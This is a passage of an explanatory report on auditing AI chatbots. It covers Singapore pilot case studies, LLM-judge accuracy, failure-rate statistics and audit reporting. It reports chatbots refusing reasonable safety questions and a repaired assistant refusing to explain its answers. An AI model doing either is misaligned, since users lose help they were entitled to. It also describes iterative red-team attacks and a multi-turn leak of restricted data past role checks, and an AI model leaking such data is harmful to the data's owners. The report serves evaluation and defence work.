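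Earlybird's system remembers transaction patterns and can skip the analysis when it recognises one, so a single mistake could affect many later entries. Knovel tested separate tasks and sequences in which earlier transactions could influence later ones. AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* reports that the system worked reliably and that the effects of isolated hostile documents did not spread beyond those documents. It adds that further memory tests "highlighted the importance of layered validation controls". This wording does not make clear whether Knovel found a fault, and the report gives no error rates.

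### The insurer's road-safety chatbot

In an unusually large audit in the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Verify AI tested a chatbot that gives road-safety advice on the website of an unnamed multinational insurer. Anyone can use the chatbot without a login. Verify AI had no-box access, so it saw only the final answers. It did not know which model the insurer used, what the filters blocked or which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The chatbot accepted messages of up to 300 characters and stopped answering after ten in a row.

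Verify AI could write questions from the road safety chatbot's main source, a public document of about 200 pages. It split the document into passages of various sizes and starting points, then had a language model generate questions from them. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* reports that the test data contained 10,000 ordinary queries, 100,000 about driving laws and habits that the document might not cover, and 50,000 hostile ones.

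A language model judged whether each answer matched the meaning of the source, and text-matching software checked the citation. Verify AI counted refusals separately, using only questions it had already judged to deserve an answer. The score for hostile queries was the share of attacks that succeeded. People checked how well the automated judges agreed with human verdicts.

The insurer's staff spent about 8 hours in meetings for the audit, and Verify AI spent about 38 hours, of which 8 went on setting up the platform, 10 on designing the tests and 20 on analysis. Fees for commercial language models came to less than £1,000, although Verify AI also ran open models on its own hardware. Twenty hours of analysis for 160,000 queries is less than half a second per query, so the findings depend almost entirely on the automated judges. The published account also mentions "several hundred thousand"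 queries without explaining the difference. Perhaps Verify AI sent many questions more than once to test consistency.

Verify AI found that the chatbot frequently hallucinated and often refused reasonable questions about safety. Many of the errors in its accuracy scores were refusals, not wrong answers. The insurer could not have learned from a single accuracy score whether the chatbot might need a looser filter to reduce refusals or better retrieval to stop it from inventing driving rules.

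But Verify AI could not establish the causes. From outside, a wrong stopping distance for a wet road looks the same whether the retrieval step fetched the wrong passage, the model ignored the right one or the model relied on something it learned in training. A refusal might come from a filter on the question, from the model or from a filter on the answer. AIDX Tech had the same problem with AGILTrust's refusals and empty replies.

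Without the retrieved passages, Verify AI had trouble even confirming that an answer was a hallucination, which it defined as a claim unsupported by any evidence, "retrieved or otherwise". The insurer's engineers could presumably have traced many failures through their own logs, but whether they did is not public.

### Changi Airport's AskMax, tested by two firms

AskMax, a chatbot on the website and app of Singapore's Changi Airport, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The airport operator, Changi Airport Group, had two firms test it during the pilot, and AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* covers both tests. PRISM Eval examined how the chatbot responded to hostile prompts, and Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers' conversations with it.

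| | PRISM Eval | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How hard is it to make AskMax produce harmful content? | How often does AskMax fail people with ordinary requests? |
| Inputs | About 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, such as hate and illegal activity | About 100 conversations of several turns on each topic |
| Judges | One language model | Three automated judges, for invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal |
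| Failure | A score of 3 or more on a scale from -2 to +4 | A judge flags the reply |
| Main measure | Average number of steps needed to get an undesirable reply | Rate of each fault, by topic |
| Left out | Factual accuracy | Sustained attacks |

On PRISM Eval's scale, -2 is a complete refusal and +4 is full compliance with detailed harmful information. A score of 2 counts as acceptable, although it is well above a refusal. PRISM Eval's software refined its prompts based on AskMax's replies, so the firm could report how many steps the software needed. The work had three phases: a baseline test, improvements and a follow-up test of their effect. PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours, and AskMax's developer spent roughly another week connecting the chatbot to the testing software. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform during the pilot and had to adjust its scripts to finish the remaining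 categories, so comparisons between early and late categories may not be entirely fair.

Guardrails AI tested a copy of AskMax with a snapshot of the live knowledge base. The hallucination judge split each reply into claims and checked each one against the knowledge base. A publicly available model flagged toxic language, and a classifier trained on observed examples detected over-refusal. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their verdicts matched criteria it had discussed with the airport, and human reviewers checked a sample from every topic. Guardrails AI used the same knowledge base to generate the conversations and to check the answers, so the judge would have marked replies that repeated outdated information from it as correct.

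It is unclear whether the simulated travellers reacted to AskMax's replies. Guardrails AI generated the conversations and then "replayed" them against the copy of AskMax, which suggests the travellers' messages were fixed in advance.

Partway through the simulations, the team noticed recurring patterns and changed its priorities. That is sensible when the aim is to find faults, but it makes an overall failure rate harder to interpret, because the mix of questions may depend on where the testers had already found problems.

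Neither firm's test could replace the other's. A chatbot could politely send passengers to the wrong terminal and still pass all 27,000 of PRISM Eval's prompts, while one that answers every ordinary traveller correctly might still produce hateful text after enough attempts. A stricter filter might improve PRISM Eval's results but cause more of the refusals that Guardrails AI counted.

Even after 27,000 prompts, nobody could say whether AskMax was robust enough, because the industry had no accepted threshold for public-facing chatbots. The airport and PRISM Eval instead judged the results against internal expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with models on its own leaderboard, but those models lacked AskMax's filters and retrieval, so a better result from AskMax would be unsurprising. An industry threshold based on the number of attack steps would also be hard to set, because a stronger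 attacking tool needs fewer steps against the same assistant. Firms would need equally strong tools to apply a rule such as "at least 50 steps" consistently.

### A company chatbot with access to databases

AskMax and the road-safety chatbot answer mostly from documents. CityInsights, which Knovel Engineering tested in the 2026 sandbox, uses tools to query a company's data. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property group, built it to give managers figures on sales, leases, hotels and finance. One AI agent checks the user's role and passes the question to another agent, which queries the relevant data. A manager with access only to property data should not be able to obtain a hotel's revenue.

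Knovel tested seven user accounts across four business areas, which gives 28 combinations in which the assistant should either answer or refuse. It also asked questions that mixed permitted and forbidden data, which the assistant should answer only in part, and ambiguous questions, for which it should ask for clarification. When a restricted account received a suspicious figure, the testers compared it with the reply to an authorised account to see whether the assistant had leaked a real number or made one up.

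Knovel tested accuracy by asking for the same figure in different words and checking the answers against the application's own tables and graphs, which the company's staff had vetted. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*, the assistant gave the average remaining lease on one property as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 years in another. Knovel considered this more than a rounding difference, though 0.0177 rounds to 0.02. The assistant failed more clearly when it replied "unknown" although a value existed.

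The most important finding was that the assistant refused a request for restricted data in a new session but complied with the same request after several legitimate questions. A test made up of single questions would have missed this leak. The length of the conversation did not cause the leak by itself, because the wording of the request also mattered.

After the company made repairs, Knovel tested the assistant again. The leak was gone and the figures were consistent, but the assistant now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had explained them properly before. Knovel caught the new fault because it repeated tests that the assistant had previously passed, and it attributed the fault to excessive repair.

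Knovel spent about 240 hours on roughly 1,000 interactions, including the second round, while Verify AI spent 38 hours on 160,000 queries. Knovel's people reviewed every anomaly and ambiguous reply. The number of test cases in a report is therefore a poor measure of how closely auditors examined the assistant.

### What the published cases leave out

None of these accounts gives a failure rate. For the road-safety chatbot, "frequent" hallucinations might mean 3% of answers or 30%. The insurer's case study also omits the refusal rate, the share of hostile queries that succeeded and how closely the judges agreed with people. For AskMax, the airport and its testers did not publish the number of topics, how often each fault occurred, the average number of steps to a harmful reply before and after the improvements, or what the improvements were. Neither account includes the test questions or the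 replies.

Readers therefore cannot check whether AskMax improved, whether it is safer than another airport's chatbot, or whether the insurer's chatbot was fit for public use. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport executive says the simulation identified overlooked cases and the report highlighted areas needing improvement. This is some evidence that the test was useful, but it comes from a satisfied customer on the tester's own website.

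The omissions are mostly deliberate, since the sandbox lets participants keep their scores private. AI Verify Foundation also has the deployer and the tester write the case study together, so words such as "frequent" and "reliable" are the participants' own descriptions. Publishing the rates might embarrass a company that volunteered for testing and discourage others from volunteering. The case studies are good guides to method, but they can't serve as evidence that a particular assistant works.

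A published error rate can be hard to interpret if the report doesn't explain what was counted. LRQA, an assurance company, announced the results of a project on a voice agent that the firm Krew supplies to financial companies. LRQA reviewed Krew's governance, and the testing firm Coval ran more than 5,000 simulations. The announcement reports a 100% pass rate on "compliance-critical metrics" and error rates in the low single digits of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If Coval counted whole calls, one faulty call in 5,000 would be two basis points, so these rates would mean one or two faulty calls, or perhaps a handful. If it counted individual replies, many more calls could have contained an error. The announcement doesn't define the metrics or what counts as an error, and it doesn't describe the simulated callers.

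## From transcripts to a failure rate

After testing, the auditor has a set of transcripts and needs a failure rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant breaks a clause of the contract. A judge gives a verdict on each transcript, and the auditor uses the count to estimate the failure rate in conversations that nobody tested. Both steps introduce errors, which can be larger than the thresholds in the contract.

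### Rules, people and language models as judges

People and language models were the most common judges in the Singapore pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The third option was a rule, meaning ordinary software that looks for something exact. For the fictional returns assistant, a rule searches the system's log for a transfer to staff. It costs almost nothing to run, always gives the same verdict and rarely errs on such a question. Rules do worse on prose. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which sorted thousands of replies into refusals and answers, lists cases where keyword matching often fails. A reply that opens with "it's important to note that" and then gives no substance is in effect a refusal, although it contains no refusing word. A keyword rule may also mistake a reply for a refusal when it opens with a disclaimer but then supplies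 the harmful material.

Rules that measure shared words have a similar weakness. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and then compared automated judges with those labels. One model got 153 of 300 answers wrong, and a word-overlap score missed 83 of those errors, even with its best cut-off. But *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that word overlap tracked human judgement well for checking summaries. The difference probably lies in the task, since a wrong answer to a quiz question may differ from the right one by a single name.

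People are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but they miss things too. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations and agreed on 90% of them. One found 15 faulty and the other found 9, and in seven of their eight disagreements one reader had overlooked a real defect. Human counts of failures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Cheap reviewers are worse. *Real-World Summarization* describes paying almost £800 for online workers, only 24% of whom passed a simple attention check. Using several reviewers per transcript helps. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the majority verdict of three trained reviewers was closer to the experts' verdict than a single reviewer's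 was.

A language model acting as judge receives the clause, the reply and any reference text, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. The verdict can depend on how its instructions are worded. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven such judges with two sets of instructions. The stricter set required them to flag anything the reference answer did not support, and the looser set required them to flag only contradictions and false details. Under the stricter instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of one model's 147 correct answers, mostly because they included true details missing from the short reference. Under the looser instructions it wrongly flagged 40, but it missed 17 wrong answers, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed. Using a strong model as judge does not guarantee that it will apply the intended test.

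The right wording depends on what the judge is grading. The returns assistant must not add conditions that aren't in the policy, so its judge should use the strict test, but a judge of general helpfulness should not.

### Judges that flag too much or too little

A language model used as a judge can report far more violations than people do. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow company policies, two people labelled 208 cases and disagreed about one. On the other 207, the model reported violations in 77% and the people in 20%. Judges can also object to wording that a client's policy requires. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of banking assistants, the manual required the assistant to say that a transfer was "under standard processing" when the bank was screening it. The judges often labelled this as misleading, and the study excluded those labels. An auditor should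 probably raise such cases with the client, because the judge may have found a real problem with the policy.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite fault in an ordering chatbot's built-in quality check, which missed real failures. In one batch of tests it caught two of nine recurring problems that people had found, and in a batch of 100 conversations it caught none of 23 defects. It missed mainly faults that spread over several turns, such as treating "confirm my order" as referring to the wrong basket. The model inside the check often detected these faults, and in a set of 220 conversations it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its form had no category for such faults, and the software that decided pass or fail ignored the form's scores. Lumivate, the company that studied the chatbot, chose difficult conversations, so other judges may not miss as much. Still, the cause was an ordinary design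 mistake, and an auditor can look for it by planting known failures and checking that they reach the final count.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with people 87% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (89%). But a judge's accuracy can vary between clauses. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge caught nearly all confidentiality violations, but only 39% of its confidentiality flags were correct. The same judge caught 86% of violations of authorisation rules, and 68% of its flags for them were correct. An auditor therefore needs to check the judge separately for each clause.

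A high agreement percentage can mean little when failures are rare. If an assistant fails in 2% of conversations, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 98% of the time. That judge would score 0 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges, using about 541,000 judgments. On a widely used set of paired answers, the best judge agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

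They also found that a consistent judge can still be biased, since one small model gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs but favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Position bias matters when an auditor asks a judge to compare replies from before and after a repair, and the auditor can measure it by presenting each pair in both orders. A preference for longer answers, which earlier studies had reported as a serious problem, was very small in all 21 models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models tend to favour their own output, so an auditor has reason to choose a judge from a different family than the assistant's model. Newer models may judge better than the ones in these studies, but an auditor can only find out by comparing their verdicts with people's.

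### Correcting the count

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. To estimate both, people label a sample of the transcripts, called a calibration set, and the auditor compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The counts in *PROBE* imply that the judge flagged 38 of 42 real violations, a sensitivity of 0.90, but passed only 44 of 165 acceptable cases, a specificity of 0.27.

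If p is the true failure rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity, the judge will on average flag a share q of the replies:

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

The first part is the real failures it catches, and the rest is false alarms. Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of the returns assistant's replies. The corrected failure rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In 1,000 replies, that means about 39 real failures, of which the judge catches 31, plus about 29 false alarms among the other 961. The uncorrected rate is about 1.5 times the corrected one, even though the judge misclassifies only about 37 of the 1,000 replies.

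Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges and give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. They define sensitivity as the rate at which the judge marks correct answers as correct, so anyone using their formulas to estimate a failure rate has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

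The confidence interval for the failure rate can be wide. Suppose the judge flagged 60 of 1,000 test replies, and people had labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable replies to measure its accuracy. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% interval from zero to about 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to nearly every reply. With 1,000 acceptable replies in the calibration set instead of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 1.6% to 6.5%. Labelling hundreds of good replies is tedious, so a hurried auditor will be tempted to label mainly the flagged ones, but the auditor can't use those to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

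The correction also becomes unstable as the denominator, se + sp − 1, approaches zero, which is its value for a judge that guesses at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that a judge's accuracy can depend on whose answers it is reading. On a set of biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 when it marked one model's answers and 0.38 when it marked another's. Applying one model's calibration to both can make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that appears to confirm the wrong ranking. For the same reason, an auditor should not reuse judge accuracy figures from another client's assistant. A repaired assistant may also need a new calibration sample, since its replies may have changed in a way that affects the judge's accuracy.

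If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the real failure rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the real rate from such a judge's output. The auditor needs to know separately what share of failures the judge would have caught.

### What zero failures show

Suppose now that the judge is perfect and the auditor runs 300 conversations in which customers ask to return unwanted goods after the 30 days. The returns assistant never promises a refund. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure may not have turned up.

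If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the conversations are independent. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an audit finds no failures in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with stressing that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

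For 300 conversations the bound is 0.99%. If the shop's assistant handles 50,000 such conversations a month, a test with no failures is compatible with up to about 500 wrongly promised refunds every month. The real number may be far lower, and the result is not evidence that it is close to 500.

The shop's contract allows this clause to fail in at most one conversation in 100, so 300 clean conversations are just enough (the minimum is 299). The other three clauses have looser limits and leave room for a few failures. With 300 independent conversations for each clause and a perfect judge, the results needed are:

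| Clause of the returns assistant | Limit in the contract | Most failures allowed in 300 | Upper bound at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late returns | 1% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Valid returns | 3% | 3 | 2.6% |
| General questions | 2% | 1 | 1.6% |
| Transfers to staff | 2% | 1 | 1.6% |

Four failures in 300 valid returns would be a rate of 1.3%, well below the 3% limit, but the upper bound would be slightly above 3%. The contract should state whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. Clients will usually prefer the observed rate, but someone relying on the report should prefer the bound.

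A small test can also fail a good assistant. An assistant that wrongly promises refunds in 0.5% of late returns has half the failure rate the contract allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. An auditor can reduce this problem by running more conversations and allowing some failures. For instance, one failure in 473 conversations, or two in 628, also supports a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

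Supporting a lower failure rate takes far more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 2,995 clean tests to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 299,572 to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. At 50,000 conversations a month, the first rate would mean 50 failures a month and the second would mean one every two months. A few hundred clean tests are still real evidence that an assistant doesn't fail as often as once in a hundred conversations, but they are almost no evidence about failures that happen once in ten thousand.

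Verify AI's low costs on the road-safety chatbot suggest that 300,000 tests are affordable, but judging the replies is harder. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 would raise about 9,000 false alarms in 300,000 acceptable replies, and people would have to read all of them to establish that there were no real failures. A judge that misses more failures also raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If a judge catches 80% of failures and flags nothing in 300 conversations, the upper bound is about 1.2%. If it catches only 22%, the share of recurring problems that the ordering chatbot's check caught in one batch, the bound is about 4.5%. Both figures assume that the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity exactly.

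### Tests that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but audit tests rarely are. An auditor who needs 300 questions may write 30 and ask a language model for ten variants of each. If the assistant correctly answers "Can I return headphones I bought 40 days ago?", it will probably also correctly answer the same question about a kettle, so the second question adds little information.

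Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. ρ is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from unrelated questions, and 1 if all the variants in a group pass or fail together. The auditor divides the number of tests by the design effect to get the effective sample size.

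With 30 templates of ten variants each and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between variants of the same template, the design effect is 3.7. The 300 conversations then provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. With no failures in the test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.6%, or up to about 1,800 failures in the shop's 50,000 conversations, so the late-returns clause no longer passes.

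Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only a shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group of questions has its own failure rate. With the same assumptions, that model gives an upper bound of about 2.3%. The shortcut is too pessimistic here, but the clause fails on either calculation. If all ten variants always passed or failed together, the auditor would effectively have run 30 tests, and the bound would be 9.5%.

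An auditor can estimate the correlation when some groups contain failures, but a run with no failures gives no information about whether failures would have clustered. The auditor then has to assume a value or borrow one from an earlier round of testing. An auditor who reports a 1% bound without mentioning templates has in effect assumed a correlation of zero. Writing more templates with fewer variants is better than arguing about the value. With 150 templates of two variants and the same correlation, the design effect is only 1.3.

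### Running the same question again

Running each question several times helps find intermittent faults. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will catch the fault 10% of the time, and five runs will catch it 41% of the time.

Five runs of 60 questions are not 300 independent tests. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Miller (2024) as saying that "multiple answers to the same question would violate the assumption of independent draws". Miller recommends averaging the results for each question, then calculating the uncertainty across questions. The same design-effect formula applies, with the repeated runs of each question as a group.

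Whether extra runs are worthwhile depends on what the auditor wants to know. *New Report* (February 2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can make the estimate for the fixed set very precise, but they do much less for the wider population because they can't show how the assistant would handle a question outside the set. An audit nearly always concerns the wider population, since the shop's customers will ask questions the auditor didn't.

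When auditors run each question several times, they can count failures by question as well as by reply or conversation. Kaur gives an example from the documentation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful reply. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive replies, and nobody can calculate the share of harmful replies from the published figures.

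Having the same judge rate a reply again adds little information, for similar reasons. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. The ten ratings held as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, because a model that misreads a reply tends to misread it every time. A panel of different models works better. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, a majority vote of three models closed most of the gap between the best single model and a trained human reviewer.

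### Many clauses at once

A 95% bound is wrong up to one time in twenty. If a contract has 20 clauses and the auditor reports a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one true failure rate lies above its bound can reach 64% when the results are independent. The auditor can guard against this by dividing the 5% chance of error by the number of clauses. Each of the 20 bounds then has 99.75% confidence, and 300 clean conversations per clause support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%. A 1% limit for every clause would require 597 clean conversations per clause.

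This correction is unnecessary if the shop will launch only when every clause passes, because an assistant that exceeds the limit on any one clause still has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. It is needed when someone picks out the successes, for instance when a vendor advertises the 17 clauses that passed and leaves out the other three. However, requiring every clause to pass can reject an assistant that is well within every limit. Suppose four clauses each have a 1% limit and 300 tests, and the assistant fails each clause in only one conversation in 1,000. It would fail the audit about 70% of the time.

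### Severity

A failure rate counts every breach equally. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record whether an answer is wrong but not how badly. The returns assistant might forget to explain how to send back a coat, which is a nuisance, or wrongly tell a customer that she can return an expensive laptop after 40 days, which could cost her or the shop a lot of money.

An auditor can give each kind of failure a weight and add up the points. If a false promise counts 10 points and a missing instruction one, an assistant with two false promises gets the same score as one with 20 missing instructions. The shop might reasonably accept one of these assistants and reject the other, so an auditor who publishes a weighted score should also publish the separate counts. The weights are the client's opinion, and a client who sets them after seeing the results can choose the score.

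Severity should also affect how much testing a clause gets. Kaur derives this by comparing the harm of launching an unsafe system with the harm of delaying a safe one. Suppose the first is 100 times as bad, and the decision-maker starts with even odds on whether the system is safe. The decision-maker would need 915 tests without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from 1% well enough to justify a launch, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%. So the shop should devote more of its testing to false promises than to missing instructions, even if missing instructions are far more common.

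### Retesting after repairs

Rerunning only the failed cases after engineers have made repairs is a common way to show improvement, but it can show improvement where there is none. Suppose an assistant breaks a clause at random in 4% of conversations, whatever the question. In 300 conversations, the auditor will find about 12 failures. If the engineers change nothing and the auditor reruns those 12, the assistant will probably fail one or none of them, since each has only a 4% chance of failing again. Nearly all the faults would then appear to be fixed. Real assistants fail partly at random and partly because of the question, so the results of a real retest combine this effect of chance with the effect of any repairs.

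Engineers who see the failed cases can also fix them too narrowly. For example, they might add an instruction about headphones bought 40 days ago, while the assistant still gives wrong answers about kettles. After repairs to the ordering chatbot, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a fresh set of conversations and found 14 further recurring problems, several of which were old faults that had come back. A retest on only the original cases might have missed the new problems.

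The old cases are still useful for checking that specific faults have gone and that earlier successes have survived. But to measure a new failure rate, the auditor needs new conversations, drawn in the same way as the originals and kept from the engineers until the repairs are finished. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a testing programme that NIST announced in July 2026 keeps its test data hidden from AI developers, because results become inflated when test questions end up in a model's training data. A private auditor can do the same with a reserve set, but only until the client sees the questions.

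Proving an improvement takes many more conversations than most audits have. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the few hundred cases typical of the pilot, a tester can tell that a glaring fault has gone, but not that a repair halved an already low failure rate.

### Failure rates and attack success rates

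All of these calculations apply to conversations drawn from a stated population, such as requests to return unwanted goods after 30 days. If the auditor tests some topics more heavily than customers ask about them, the results need reweighting. Suppose the shop's assistant fails in 1% of conversations about delivery, 2% about returns and 10% about gift cards, and the auditor ran equal numbers of each. The plain average is 4.3%. If 80% of customers ask about delivery, 15% about returns and 5% about gift cards, the overall rate for customers is 1.6%. Calculations on the transcripts cannot show whether these shares match what the assistant's actual users will ask about.

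The success rate of deliberate attacks does not measure how often an assistant will fail in use. If 20 of 200 hostile messages get a forbidden reply, the auditor would need to know how many customers will attack the assistant, and how skilled and persistent they will be, to convert that 10% into a failure rate in use. A shop that has not yet launched its assistant cannot know this.

Attack success rates are hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims that one system is safer than another depend on comparing unlike things. For example, success rates depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. If each independent attempt against an assistant has a 10% chance of working, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

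Kaur explains why a failed attack may also prove little. Suppose a red-teaming procedure breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the shop's assistant, the odds that the assistant is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If the procedure instead breaks 85% of safe systems, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. When a red-team firm advertises a high success rate, a client also needs to know how often the firm's attacks work on acceptably safe systems.

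An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one attack, not 100 tests, so using n = 100 in the rule of three would give an unjustified bound. Kaur recommends repeating the entire procedure with a different operator or starting point, and counting those repetitions. For the shop, if five separate attackers all fail to obtain a false refund promise, that gives five results. The auditor can report them next to the 300 ordinary conversations but should not add them to that total.

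## What a report must contain to count as evidence

A reader outside the audit, such as a board member or a business customer, sees the failure rate but not the work behind it. To rely on that rate, the reader must be able to follow each step from the clause to the conclusion, either in the report or in records the auditor will show on request.

### From the clause to the conclusion

Suppose a report concludes that the fictional returns assistant wrongly promises a refund in at most 1% of conversations about late returns. The report needs ten elements to support this conclusion.

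| Element | Without it, a reader cannot conclude that |
|---|---|
| The clause, word for word, with its limit and examples | a reply that passed was a correct reply |
| The version record | the result describes the assistant that customers use |
| A test plan, dated before testing began | the auditor reported all the results and not just the good ones |
| The sampling: sources of the questions, number of templates and variants | the rate applies to customers and not just to the test questions |
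| Full transcripts, with tool logs | the verdicts were right, since nobody can reread the replies |
| Validation of the judge against people | few flagged replies means few failures |
| Exclusions, with reasons | the total is complete |
| Counts and upper bounds | the true failure rate is below the limit |
| Failures found and repairs made, with results from both rounds | the repairs worked and caused no new faults |
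| Limits, including any refused access | the auditor tested everything the clause covers |

Accountants also insist on a written requirement. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, a conclusion about an AI system's fairness, for example, is open to individual interpretation without suitable criteria.

The test plan fixes the questions, the measures and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Scientists call this pre-registration, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it for audits of the companies that develop the most powerful models. Suppose the returns assistant's true rate of false promises is 1%. A set of 300 conversations then has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. If the auditor can discard any set with a failure and try again, up to five sets in all, the chance of getting a clean set rises to 22%. A report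 that contained only the clean set would look the same in both cases. Auditors should still be free to follow up something unexpected, as long as they report the extra conversations separately and calculate the bound only from the planned ones.

Excluding test conversations can change a result just as easily. Some conversations go wrong for reasons unrelated to the assistant, for instance because the simulated customer contradicts itself about the purchase date. If the auditor runs 330 conversations, discards 30 and finds no failures in the other 300, the upper bound is 1%. If two of the discarded conversations contained a false promise, the full result would be two failures in 330, with a bound of about 1.9%, and the clause would fail. The report should give the number of exclusions, the reason for each and any failures among them.

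An auditor and client should agree to keep the transcripts for at least as long as anyone relies on the report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a made-up audit finding in which a company's incident logs recorded too little of each conversation, and routine deletion had removed key data before anyone investigated.

The auditor doesn't have to hand over every transcript, because questions the company's engineers haven't seen are useful for a retest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, retain or train on test material without the auditor's consent. That is too strict for most assistant audits, since the company has to see the failures to fix them. The auditor could share the failed conversations and withhold the rest.

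Clients usually have time to fix failures before the auditor finishes the report, so a reader who sees only the final round can't tell whether a report with no failures followed a first round with none or with forty. The client should also be able to correct factual errors in a draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, which makes it harder for a client to soften a finding unnoticed.

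### Examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

Accountants have standard ways to tell readers how much work supports a conclusion. In the United States, the Auditing Standards Board of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the standards for attestation, which is reporting on matters other than ordinary financial statements. Section AT-C 105 applies to all attestation work, and further sections apply to each type of engagement (*Proposed attestation changes*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

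In an examination (AT-C 205 and 206), the accountant gathers enough evidence to give reasonable assurance, stated as an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria. A review (AT-C 210) gives limited assurance. The accountant gathers less evidence, mainly by asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of line, and concludes whether the subject needs any material change to meet the criteria. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement (AT-C 215), the accountant carries out specific steps and reports the factual results without an opinion or conclusion. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) gives the definitions.

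None of these definitions contains a percentage. A 95% upper bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample, while an accountant who gives reasonable assurance must also be satisfied that the evidence is reliable.

Examinations come in two forms. Under section 205, the client makes a claim, such as "our assistant breaks this clause in under 1% of conversations", and the accountant checks it. Under section 206, the client makes no claim about the result and the accountant measures the subject directly, according to MNCPA, the Minnesota accountants' society.

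These standards don't bind testing firms that aren't accounting firms, but such firms should be careful with the word "assurance". Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware says in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that it is often a regulated term. Caseware calls its own document an "evaluation report".

### What an assistant audit most resembles

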